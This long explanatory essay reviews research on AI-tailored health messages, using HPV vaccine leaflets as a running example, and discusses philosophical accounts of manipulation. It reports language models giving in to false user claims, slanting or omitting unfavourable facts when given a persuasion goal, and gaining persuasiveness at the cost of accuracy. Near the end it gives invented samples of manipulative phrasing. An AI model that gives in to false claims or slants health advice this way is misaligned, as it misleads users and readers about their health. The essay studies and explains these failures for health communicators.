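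The type of question mattered even more. The models gave in 16.6% of the time on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other four types. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the 16.6% only to 13.7%. Only 45 of the 500 questions were of this type, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap between this type and the others is large.

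The studies seem to disagree about whether the model or the subject matters more. Peng and colleagues found that differences between models dominated, while Ping and colleagues found more variation between questions than between models. This is probably because the first study tested 19 models on three requests and the second tested five models on 500 questions, so each had more room to reveal the kind of difference it found to be larger.

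Both studies used language models as judges. In *SycoEval-EM*, two physicians checked 95 conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the judges about when a model had given in. But one physician thought the model had avoided the patient's request in about 5% of those conversations, and the other thought so in about 11%, while the panel classified none that way. One judge classified some as avoidance, but the other two outvoted it. Ping and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the five models under test.

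### From a user who pushes to a reader who is absent

The parents who will read a leaflet don't pressure the model in this way, so these rates of giving in can't be used to estimate how often it changes a leaflet to fit their assumed beliefs.

Some of the results do apply to the officer, who is a user. Suppose the officer writes, "As a public health physician, I need a leaflet explaining that HPV only affects women." In Ping and colleagues' experiment, models were more likely to accept a false claim when the user stated a professional role, and when the claim was about who is at risk. Adding a citation wouldn't necessarily make the model check the claim more closely. Invented sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim when they came with the question, but less likely when the user produced them later to challenge an answer.

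Revising a draft can also introduce errors. An officer who replies to a good draft with "this will scare them, say that it's mainly a women's problem" is challenging a correct answer, and that is when the models gave in most. Checking the final version against the core is safer than assuming it kept what was right in the first draft.

For the leaflets' readers, the evidence only suggests where to look for changes in facts or advice. Sentences about who is at risk are worth checking early, because models gave way most easily on that subject and tailored leaflets contain many of them. The officer can also test the effect of a supposed belief directly by requesting one set of leaflets for "parents" and another for "parents who think the vaccine is unnecessary". The second set should explain more fully why the vaccine is needed. If it recommends the vaccine less firmly, the model is changing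 its advice to suit the belief.

Only El and Zou trained models to please an audience other than the user, and their results suggest that such training doesn't inevitably make a model drift from the facts. In their example of a social media post, the model kept to its source material after one of the two training methods but departed from it after the other.

### True sentences that mislead

Omissions are the hardest changes to catch. Consider another invented HPV message, for parents whom the model assumes to be reluctant:

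> Most HPV infections clear up on their own. The vaccine often causes a sore arm. Your child can have it later.

All three sentences are true, but a parent could easily conclude from them that the vaccine is a nuisance with little point. The tailoring resembles sycophancy because the message leaves out that some infections cause cancer, that the vaccine prevents most of those cancers, and that it works best before exposure.

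*RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public discourse, found that most misleading cases came from unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission, lost context or misattribution rather than outright fabrication. The study measures how misleading a message is by comparing the interpretation it encourages with the one the evidence supports.

How often models leave out facts seems to depend on whether the prompt supplies them. In the smoking audit, the models had to choose the facts themselves, and they left out different ones for different users. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) supplied the facts instead. It used 160 scenarios, 20 of them about healthcare, in which somebody faces a decision with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised the six facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol.

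Even when given a goal, the models included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, barely fewer than the 99.6% in the neutral summaries, but they presented the facts differently. When the researchers paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one, the favourable fact came first in about 11 more pairs out of every 100 than in the neutral summaries. All 12 model configurations also described the facts in terms that suited the institution, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues connect this to research on "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead.

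Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the experiment is weak evidence about leaflets with room for only half of what matters. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than their goal, since only the neutral set restricted the model to the supplied facts. Even so, supplying the core facts seems to prevent omissions well but does little to prevent slanted presentation. The slant was moderate in the healthcare scenarios, weaker than in those about media, workplaces and finance.

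The comparison table catches omissions because the officer lists the facts first and then checks the message for each one. A fact-checker who checks only the claims in the message can miss what was left out. Every leaflet omits most of what doctors know about a disease, and the table doesn't show how much to include. If space is short, the officer can at least cut the same facts from every version, unless there is a medical reason to treat some readers differently.

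The officer also can't use the table to spot a message that contains the whole core but puts the risk in the last line, after three cheerful paragraphs. To check for this, the officer can give the draft to a few parents and ask what they would do, and what they think would happen if they waited two years. If the parents say waiting would make no difference, the leaflet needs rewriting, even if it includes every fact.

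## Testing whether tailored messages persuade better than plain ones

Suppose the officer's rural leaflet has passed every check so far. It contains the whole factual core, the long drive is real, and several local parents have said they like it. Tailoring still takes more work than writing one leaflet for everybody, because somebody has to check each version. The extra work is worthwhile only if rural parents are more likely to act after reading the rural leaflet than after reading the plain one.

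### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

A fair test randomly gives each reader a matched, mismatched or generic message. A fourth group that reads nothing shows whether any of the messages works at all. Without random assignment, a health officer might send a leaflet written for rural readers to villages and a plain one to the city, and a difference in vaccination could then come from the places instead of the leaflets.

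Here are invented results for rural parents, who rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have their child vaccinated:

| Message | Average intention |
|---|---|
| Rural leaflet (matched) | 60 |
| Plain leaflet (generic) | 58 |
| City leaflet (mismatched) | 50 |
| None | 45 |

The officer would never send rural parents the city leaflet, so the relevant comparison is between the rural leaflet and the plain one, and the rural leaflet does better by two points. A researcher who compared only the matched and mismatched leaflets would find a gap of ten points and might conclude that tailoring works well, but eight of those points come from the mismatched leaflet doing worse than the plain one.

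Mismatched messages are still worth including in the test. If the rural leaflet persuades rural parents better than the plain one, it may suit them better, or it may be a better leaflet for anyone. Giving it to some city parents can show which is true. If it also beats the plain leaflet with them, the department should send it to everyone.

The three messages also need to be equally good, with the same facts, a similar length and the same instruction to persuade. When readers compare messages side by side, the order matters too. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) had 138 people compare six vaccine messages with versions that ChatGPT had edited. ChatGPT's versions averaged +0.79 on a scale from −5 to 5 when they came first and −1.21 when they came second. Different messages filled the two positions, so order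 may not explain the whole gap, but it could easily hide a small effect of tailoring.

### Why small effects need large samples

Researchers often express an effect as a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If parents' intentions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 2.5 points is a d of 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

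n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which researchers call the power of the test. For d = 0.1 this gives about 1,570 people per group, or more than 4,700 for a test with matched, mismatched and generic messages. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample. A d of 0.5 needs only 63 people per group, while a d of 0.05 needs almost 6,300.

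Tailoring usually has a small effect. Before language models, the average effect of tailored print materials was r = .074, or a d of about 0.15, which takes roughly 700 people per group to detect. A trial with 100 people per group would usually miss an effect that small. Any significant effect it did find would be exaggerated, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance in a small sample.

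### Advertisements matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the most favourable evidence for AI-written tailoring. Across four studies with 1,788 people in total, personalised messages were more influential than non-personalised ones. Most of the messages were advertisements matched to the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The prompts were short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic."

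In the early studies, participants saw two versions of an advertisement, one written for each end of a personality trait, and rated on a scale which was more persuasive. More extraverted participants tended to prefer the version written for extraverts, and the same was true of openness, but agreeableness had no detectable effect. Preferences were similar when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities. Across all the studies, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

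The only health messages, which encouraged exercise, did less well. One version was written for people who focus on achieving good outcomes and the other for people who focus on avoiding bad ones. A difference of one standard deviation in this outlook was associated with a shift of only 0.12 standard deviations in preference (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27, which includes zero).

Most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones, so they can't show whether the match helped or the mismatch hurt, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge. Only the final study, with 297 people, included generic messages. ChatGPT wrote each person a personalised advertisement based on their most pronounced trait. For a weekend in Rome, people whose first advertisement was personalised rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and they were willing to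 pay $117 more. For Nike trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, neither statistically significant.

Even the Rome result doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. In Matz and colleagues' printed examples, all three personalised advertisements are longer than the generic one, and the version for extraverts adds bars, clubs and the chance to make friends. No participant saw an advertisement written for a different personality, so the longer versions might have been more persuasive to everyone. With about 150 people per group, the comparison also had 80% power only to detect effects of d = 0.32 or larger, and the difference it found was about that size.

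### Political messages matched to demographic traits

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used nearly the full design. Each of 8,587 Americans reported ten traits, including gender, education, location, age and party. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. For the matched group, it received between one and nine of the reader's real traits and was told to use them without mentioning them. For the mismatched group, it received false traits, and for the generic group, it received none. A control group read nothing.

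The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with the control group:

| Issue | Matched | Mismatched | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the matched messages were no more persuasive than the generic ones, and on the topics of China and NATO they were significantly less so. The mismatched messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones overall. Giving GPT-4 a reader's real traits therefore seems, at best, to have avoided some of the loss in persuasiveness that false traits caused. Adding more traits didn't help, and no single trait worked better than another.

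Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may be the same for nearly everybody, GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, or its messages may have suited a group's average member and put off the rest. The last two explanations would apply equally to a health leaflet that relies on what a model associates with rural parents.

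A much larger study did find a tiny benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and the other two trained models on such information together with demographic and political traits. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

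This is a stricter test of tailoring than a prompt that names a demographic group, because the model knew what each person thought and why. Even so, other changes increased persuasion far more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, about five times the benefit of personalisation. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so an officer who asks for a fact-filled leaflet has more claims to check.

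### How far the studies conflict

The two political studies are compatible. Hackenburg and Margetts's figures imply a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between matched and generic messages, from 3.6 points in favour of the generic message to 0.8 points in favour of the matched one. That range includes an advantage of 0.43 points for the matched message. The earlier study could rule out a large benefit from targeting but was too small to detect one this slight.

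The results of Matz and colleagues look more different, probably in large part because of the comparison message. If a mismatched message persuades less than a generic one, as it did in the political experiment, a test without a generic message will make tailoring look more useful than it is.

The studies also measured different outcomes: Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive or interesting a message was, whereas the political studies measured opinions on the issue itself. An extravert can enjoy a phone advertisement about parties without wanting the phone. When Matz and colleagues showed each of 320 people only one version of each message, people still rated matched messages higher, but the effect on how much they would spend or donate was small and not statistically significant.

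The choice of traits may matter too. Matz and colleagues measured personality with a questionnaire, while Hackenburg and Margetts mostly used demographic facts, which are a weaker guide to what someone finds convincing. A trip to Rome also offers something different to almost everyone, while there may be only a few good arguments for sanctions. A vaccine seems more like the sanctions, since the main reason to have it is the same for all parents. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

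### Holding the content fixed

A tailored message can also fail because the model changes the content as well as the style. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) examined this in three studies with 618 people in China. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages, one for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it. For each pair, readers marked which message they found more persuasive, which made them feel more positive and which made them more likely to act.

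The first study covered flu vaccination and smartwatches and let GPT-4 choose the content. Readers' personality predicted which message they preferred in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, the vaccine messages for more and less conscientious people. One reason may be that the messages also differed in how much useful information they gave. The smartwatch advertisement for practical people described health data, calls and payments, while the one for people open to new experiences called the watch "a timepiece of art" and gave little information about what it did.

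In the second study, Xu and colleagues named the main features in the prompt, so both versions had to cover them. Matching effects then appeared in nearly all combinations, with d between 0.32 and 0.45. In the third study, they extended the method to five other subjects, including disaster donations and bottled water, and found significant effects in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Holding the content fixed seems to make matching more dependable, but not necessarily more effective. The only effect found in the first study, with a d of 0.64 to 0.72, was larger than any in the second. The two studies used different participants, so the comparison between free and fixed content wasn't randomised. Still, the officer has another reason to settle the facts before changing the style.

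Readers of all personalities also tended to prefer a sociable style for a music festival, a kind one for disaster relief, and a responsible, down-to-earth one for the flu vaccine. Xu and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes about the topic, or shared expectations of how a message about it should sound. They found no such preference for messages about bottled water, which they had chosen as a neutral topic.

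A "matching effect" can appear even when both groups prefer the same message. In the second study, readers on average preferred the vaccine message written for conscientious people by about 0.49 standard deviations. The more and less conscientious halves of the sample differed by at most 0.45, so the less conscientious half was at most about 0.2 below the average. On these figures, that half also preferred the message for conscientious people, but by a smaller margin. A department that sent each half the message matched to it would have given the less conscientious half the version it liked less.

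None of the three studies included a generic message, and over 95% of participants in each had a degree, so they provide little evidence about readers with less schooling. But a study of Americans had similar results. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging*, Das, Bearfield and Mueller (2025) asked 2,040 people which of five attitudes to COVID-19 rules, from active resistance to full compliance, was closest to their own. The participants then compared messages about masks and distancing. People with different attitudes had similar preferences, favouring detailed information about local risks and, to a lesser extent, stories of places where following the rules had worked. Like the Chinese studies, this one measured which messages people preferred, so it can't show whether the messages led anyone to wear a mask.

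### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers pay survey participants to read messages, but people on social media can scroll past them. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written advertisements for a travel article on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They ran separate tests for British women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over.

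Each group could see one of five advertisements: an image without text, a generic text, or a text tailored in one of three ways. The first kind of tailoring changed the tone, the second added themes associated with the group, and the third emphasised parts of the article likely to interest it. These are the percentages of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on each one:

| Group | No text | Generic | Tone | Added themes | Emphasis |
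|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

Overall, none of the three kinds of tailoring significantly increased engagement. The version written in a tone meant for women did better than the generic text, but barely better than the picture alone. Among older adults, changing the tone significantly reduced engagement. Each advertisement reached only about 480 to 820 people. That was enough to reliably detect a difference of around seven percentage points, but the test could have missed smaller benefits.

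Meta's testing tool also doesn't create a true randomised experiment. It divides the audience into separate groups, but within each group its software shows the advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. The results therefore reflect both the text's appeal and Meta's choice of audience. They give a fairly realistic picture of what an advertiser gets, but are poor evidence of how people react to a text.

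El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the advertisements to 800 survey participants. Women, men and young adults most often chose the generic text as the one they would engage with, although it had no clear advantage on Meta. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the version with the adapted tone, but that version had reduced engagement in their group. An officer who asks a few parents which leaflet others would like may be misled in the same way.

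In another experiment, the researchers set no target audience and let Meta decide who saw each text. The image alone went to an audience that was 63% male. Adding a text with a tone meant for women lowered that to 54%. But two of the three texts for older adults reduced the share of viewers aged 55 or over from 14% to 8%. If the same happened with a health campaign, a shingles advertisement that a model had written for older people could reach fewer of them than a plain one. A department can guard against this by checking the age breakdown of its viewers.

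### HPV chatbots against standard materials

A chatbot can tailor a message more closely than a leaflet can, because it can respond to what a parent says. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. The trial, led from the University of Pennsylvania, included 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children, as far as they knew, hadn't had the HPV vaccine.

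About a week before the test, parents rated their reasons for not vaccinating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group read nothing, and another read about 600 words of material from their country's health authorities. The other two chatted with GPT-4o, which received each parent's main reason and instructions to encourage vaccination. It wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and in short, conversational replies for the other. Reading and chatting both lasted at least three minutes.

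Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Compared with reading nothing, the official material raised intentions the most (d = 0.53), followed by the usual chatbot (d = 0.48) and the conversational one (d = 0.33). After 45 days, only the official material still had a detectable effect (d = 0.17). Parents found the usual chatbot more empathetic than the written material and spent over a minute longer with it, but it had no measurable advantage in persuading them.

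More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups before answering the main question, which makes the comparison less certain. The trial tests the practical choice between building a chatbot and using the pages a health authority already has. It doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because a conversation differs from a web page in many ways besides addressing the parent's own worry. To isolate it, Sehgal and colleagues would have needed another chatbot that knew nothing about the parent.

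A larger trial reached a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 Americans, including parents and people who didn't yet have children. In October 2025, each participant talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or talked to the model about something else. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the vaccine conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The conversation's advantage of about two points over the brochure wasn't statistically significant. There may still be a small benefit, although the Pennsylvania trial found no sign of one.

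Other trials of HPV chatbots have had better results, but with easier comparisons. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat a CDC brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and gave their answers in the same session. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) randomised schools in China so that parents of girls aged 12 to 15 at some schools could use a chatbot. Parents with two weeks of access were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine. This evidence is important because it covers action as well as intention, but the other parents received nothing, so a good leaflet might have worked too.

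### Preference, intention and behaviour

These studies measure whether readers prefer a message, intend to follow it, or do what it recommends, with less evidence at each step. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found almost no difference between them. Ten comparisons measured attitudes or ratings of the message, one measured intentions, and one measured behaviour, in a quiz. Only one of the 12 involved personalised messages. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of how effective a message seems may overstate its actual influence.

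One study judged exercise messages only by which ones readers preferred. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, Mantena, Johnson and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 on 3,268 messages by human experts. Each message was written for one of five "stages of change", which run from not considering exercise to having an established habit. The researchers then asked 632 users of My Heart Counts, a research app that encourages physical activity, to choose between the model's messages and the experts'.

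Among participants, 85.4% preferred the model's general messages to the human-written ones, and 68.0% preferred its messages matched to their own stage. The model's lead was smaller when both sides tailored, but this doesn't show that tailoring was the cause, because the two sets of messages also differed in other ways. The study compared AI with human authors, not tailored messages with plain ones, and it didn't measure whether anyone exercised more. The participants were also unusually easy to encourage, since half already exercised regularly, and the 632 came from more than 62,000 people the researchers invited.

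Mantena and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial in the same app that offers better evidence for tailoring, because it compared tailored prompts with plain ones and measured what people did. Human experts wrote prompts that took account of each user's usual activity, and these increased daily steps more than other prompts did, such as a reminder to reach 10,000 steps. But the trial tested each kind of prompt for only seven days, and the tailoring relied on recorded activity, which a department that posts leaflets doesn't have.

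Intentions are a better sign than preferences that a message works, but people don't always act on them. In the Pennsylvania trial, all three interventions raised parents' intentions to vaccinate, but none of the three groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who had read nothing. Booking an appointment takes time, and using a chatbot or reading a web page doesn't shorten the trip to the clinic. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect on vaccination. About 9% of the parents who answered after 45 days said their child had been vaccinated, and with roughly 220 parents per group, researchers could have reliably detected an increase only if it had roughly doubled that rate.

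### Evidence on gender, rural identity and education

Very little of this evidence concerns the traits in the officer's prompt. Matz and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tailored messages mainly to personality, and the two largest experiments were about politics. The HPV chatbots responded to each parent's stated objection, and the exercise messages were matched to the reader's stage of change.

The most direct evidence is on tailoring by gender. In the political experiment, telling GPT-4 the reader's gender made its arguments no more persuasive than telling it any other trait, and targeting worked about equally well on women and men. The Meta test found no significant general benefit from writing for women or for men. Neither study concerned health, but together they give no reason to expect that the warmer style models use for women makes women more likely to act.

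The political experiment again found no advantage in tailoring messages to readers' education, and no significant difference in how well targeting worked on people with more or less schooling. Plain language is a separate matter, and can help without any tailoring. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, Chuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write simpler answers to common questions about joining clinical trials, lowering the reading level from grade 11 to grade 7. They randomly gave 440 Americans either the simpler answers or the originals.

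The simpler answers improved one measure of attitude by 0.13 points more on a seven-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The benefit was larger for older people, Black participants and people afraid of unknown treatment effects, though everyone in the group read the same text. The simpler answers were also much more positive, because the prompt asked GPT-4o to encourage people to take part, so the wording's simplicity may not fully explain the improvement.

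Tailoring to rural identity has the least evidence. Hackenburg and Margetts included location among the traits they tailored to, so GPT-4 probably wrote some arguments for people in small towns, but they didn't compare rural with urban readers. None of the other trials here tailored a message to rural life.

The officer could fill part of this gap by posting the leaflets as a trial. The department would send the rural leaflet to a randomly chosen half of its rural parents and the plain one to the rest, then count the vaccinations in its records. If 20% of parents normally respond, detecting a rise to 22% would require sending each leaflet to about 6,500 families. Few rural districts have that many, so several departments would have to run the trial together. A smaller trial could still show whether the rural leaflet is doing serious harm.

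## Judging when tailoring becomes manipulation

Suppose a trial shows that the rural leaflet leads to more vaccinations than the plain one. The officer then knows that it persuades people, but the vaccination count doesn't show how. The leaflet might help parents see why the vaccine matters and where to get it, or it might frighten them into a decision they haven't thought about.

### Harmful methods and harmful results

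*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm, which comes from how a message persuades, from outcome harm, which comes from the result. Process harm arises from manipulation, which wrongs a person even if she ends up better off. The paper defines manipulation as influence that exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to undermine a person's decision-making.

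Outcome harm is the damage that follows when persuasion succeeds, and honest persuasion can cause it too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, who then develops an eating disorder. Conversely, if invented statistics in a leaflet frighten a mother into accepting a vaccine that protects her child, the result is good, but the department has still deceived her.

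Whether tailoring is manipulative depends on how the writer uses what they know about the reader. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself. Mentioning somebody's history of burnout, for example, is part of giving her good reasons to take a break. They also argue that technical language the audience can't understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, so plain wording for readers with little schooling can make a message fairer. But knowing the reader also makes manipulation more effective, because a writer who knows that somebody is anxious knows she will be easy to frighten.

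### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and an invented leaflet helps to show why. A health department sends mothers a questionnaire about family life. It then posts this version of its HPV leaflet to those who say they often worry about being bad mothers:

> HPV can cause cervical cancer, and the vaccine prevents most cases. A mother in this county lost her daughter to the disease last year. She had always meant to get her daughter vaccinated. Don't be the mother who has to live with that. Call the clinic today.

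Assume that the story and the medical facts are true.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The same reasoning applies to the leaflet, though it arrives by post. A mother can see that the story is sad but not that the department chose it for her because of her answers, so on this account the leaflet is manipulative. Susser and colleagues think that damaging a person's autonomy, or ability to run her own life, harms her more deeply than any financial loss. *Online Manipulation* (2019) gives a commercial example, citing journalists who reported that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

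Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind it aims to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in 2026) traces how his account developed. In the 1996 version, a manipulator tries to give somebody a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the standards for it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Some worry about cervical cancer is reasonable, because the disease is real and the vaccine prevents most cases. The guilt is harder to defend, since a mother who hasn't booked yet hasn't hurt anybody. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to pressure such as nagging, which can push people to act against their better judgement.

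In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk focuses on the persuader's attitude. On this account, people act manipulatively if they try to make someone do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. The leaflet gives a reason in its first sentence, but the officer would still be acting manipulatively if they chose the story because it produced the most bookings and would have used it whether or not it explained anything. Choosing the same story because mothers said it helped them understand the disease would not be manipulative.

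Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, advises against settling such cases by definition. Much influence in health care works through psychology instead of argument. Some of it bypasses reasoning, often unnoticed, as when a doctor chooses which statistic to mention. Some of it works against reasoning, through emotions or social pressure that the person may notice. She argues that either kind can be acceptable, depending on the relationship between the two people and how the influence affects autonomy.

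The questions about autonomy are whether the influence blocks or burdens any options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and how she would feel about it if she knew. The questions about the relationship are what she could reasonably expect, what the other party owes her, and whether the influence implies a lack of respect. In one of Blumenthal-Barby's examples, two doctors show patients the same vivid video of what might happen without surgery. One doctor thinks it will help the patient appreciate the consequences, while the other thinks the patient is too stupid to follow the reasons, and the patient senses it.

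The mother who gets the leaflet can still refuse the vaccine. But she would probably be upset to learn how the health department had used her worries, and she might trust its next leaflet less. People expect more honesty from a health department than from a shop, which they expect to play on their feelings.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts lead to different judgments if the department adds a line at the top of the message: "We sent you this version because you told us you worry about being a good mother." The influence is no longer hidden, so it no longer fits the definition by Susser and colleagues. It still counts as manipulation on the accounts based on unsuitable guilt or the officer's carelessness, because the added line changes neither.

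Klenk thinks manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill to show this. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation whenever the target noticed it, which would make preventing it partly the target's job.

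The accounts also differ on honest mistakes. Suppose an officer sincerely but wrongly tells parents that the vaccine's protection lasts for life, and the parents believe it. Under Noggle's 1996 account, this isn't manipulation, because the officer isn't trying to give anyone a belief that the officer considers false. Other philosophers who share Noggle's general approach judge by whether the belief is actually faulty, so they would count it as manipulation.

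Klenk's account has a different drawback, because it counts a lot of harmless behaviour as manipulation. On this account, a parent who uses a game to get a small child to bed, without caring whether the game shows the child why sleep matters, is acting manipulatively. Klenk accepts this because the account is meant to identify manipulation without assuming that it is wrong.

Language models make intention harder to judge, since it is unclear whether a model has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several responses, including tracing the manipulation back to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. This response seems the most useful for leaflets. If developers reward a model only for the number of bookings, much as El and Zou rewarded theirs for a simulated audience's approval, the model could learn to use guilt without anyone asking for it. The developers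 would still be responsible because they chose the reward.

### How cigarette companies targeted women and other groups

Cigarette companies have tailored messages to particular groups for about a century. In the late 1920s, American Tobacco told women to "reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet", presenting Lucky Strike cigarettes as a way to stay slim. In 1968 Philip Morris launched Virginia Slims for women with the slogan "You've come a long way, baby", which linked smoking to women's progress towards equality.

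In 1990 newspapers revealed R.J. Reynolds's plans for Dakota, a cigarette for young white women with no education beyond high school. The same year, the company dropped Uptown, a menthol cigarette it had planned to sell to Black smokers in Philadelphia, after protests from local groups and criticism from the federal health secretary.

A health officer might also put gender and schooling in a prompt, so the choice of traits can't be what was wrong with these campaigns. R.J. Reynolds wanted to use the Dakota profile to sell an addictive product that kills many of its users, but a health department could use the same profile to decide where to offer free help with quitting.

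The advertisements also show how a message can mislead without making a false statement. "You've come a long way, baby" contains no claim about cigarettes that anyone could check. It encourages women to associate smoking with independence, although addiction takes some independence away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have objected to the Marlboro man on similar grounds, because the advertisements linked his vitality to a product that causes lung cancer. By 1990 American cigarette advertisements had to carry a health warning, but a warning doesn't remove the association the picture creates.

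Tobacco is easy to judge because both the method and the result were harmful. A vaccine leaflet is harder to judge because the department is trying to persuade people to do something good for them.

### Eight manipulative cues

To measure process harm, researchers need something they can count. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, chose eight manipulative cues after consulting outside experts. The examples in this table are invented:

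| Cue | What the persuader does | Example in an HPV leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that acting, or failing to act, is wrong | "A caring mother would have booked by now." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one | "Without the vaccine, your daughter will get cancer." |
| Othering and maligning | Blames or disparages another group unfairly | "City people brought this virus here." |
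| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in other people or institutions | "Your doctor won't tell you the truth about HPV." |
| Doubt in perception | Makes someone distrust their own memory or judgement | "You only imagined that your son felt ill after his last vaccine." |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to follow | "You'll never have to worry about cancer again." |
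| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to do what a group does | "Every other mother in the village has said yes." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Stresses a deadline or shortage to force a decision | "Only ten doses left!" |

Fear counts as a cue only if the persuader exaggerates or invents the danger, so accurately stating the cancer risk doesn't count. The definition of guilt has no such condition and would include guilt that somebody deserves to feel. The list also leaves out flattery and cherry-picking, which were in El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list of persuasive techniques. A leaflet could therefore omit every side effect and still contain none of the eight cues.

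### Testing Gemini 3 Pro on health choices

In a study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investment and health, with 3,189 people in the health experiments.

Each of these people chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two fictitious supplements for it. One was more effective but riskier, and the other was gentler but slower or less reliable. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

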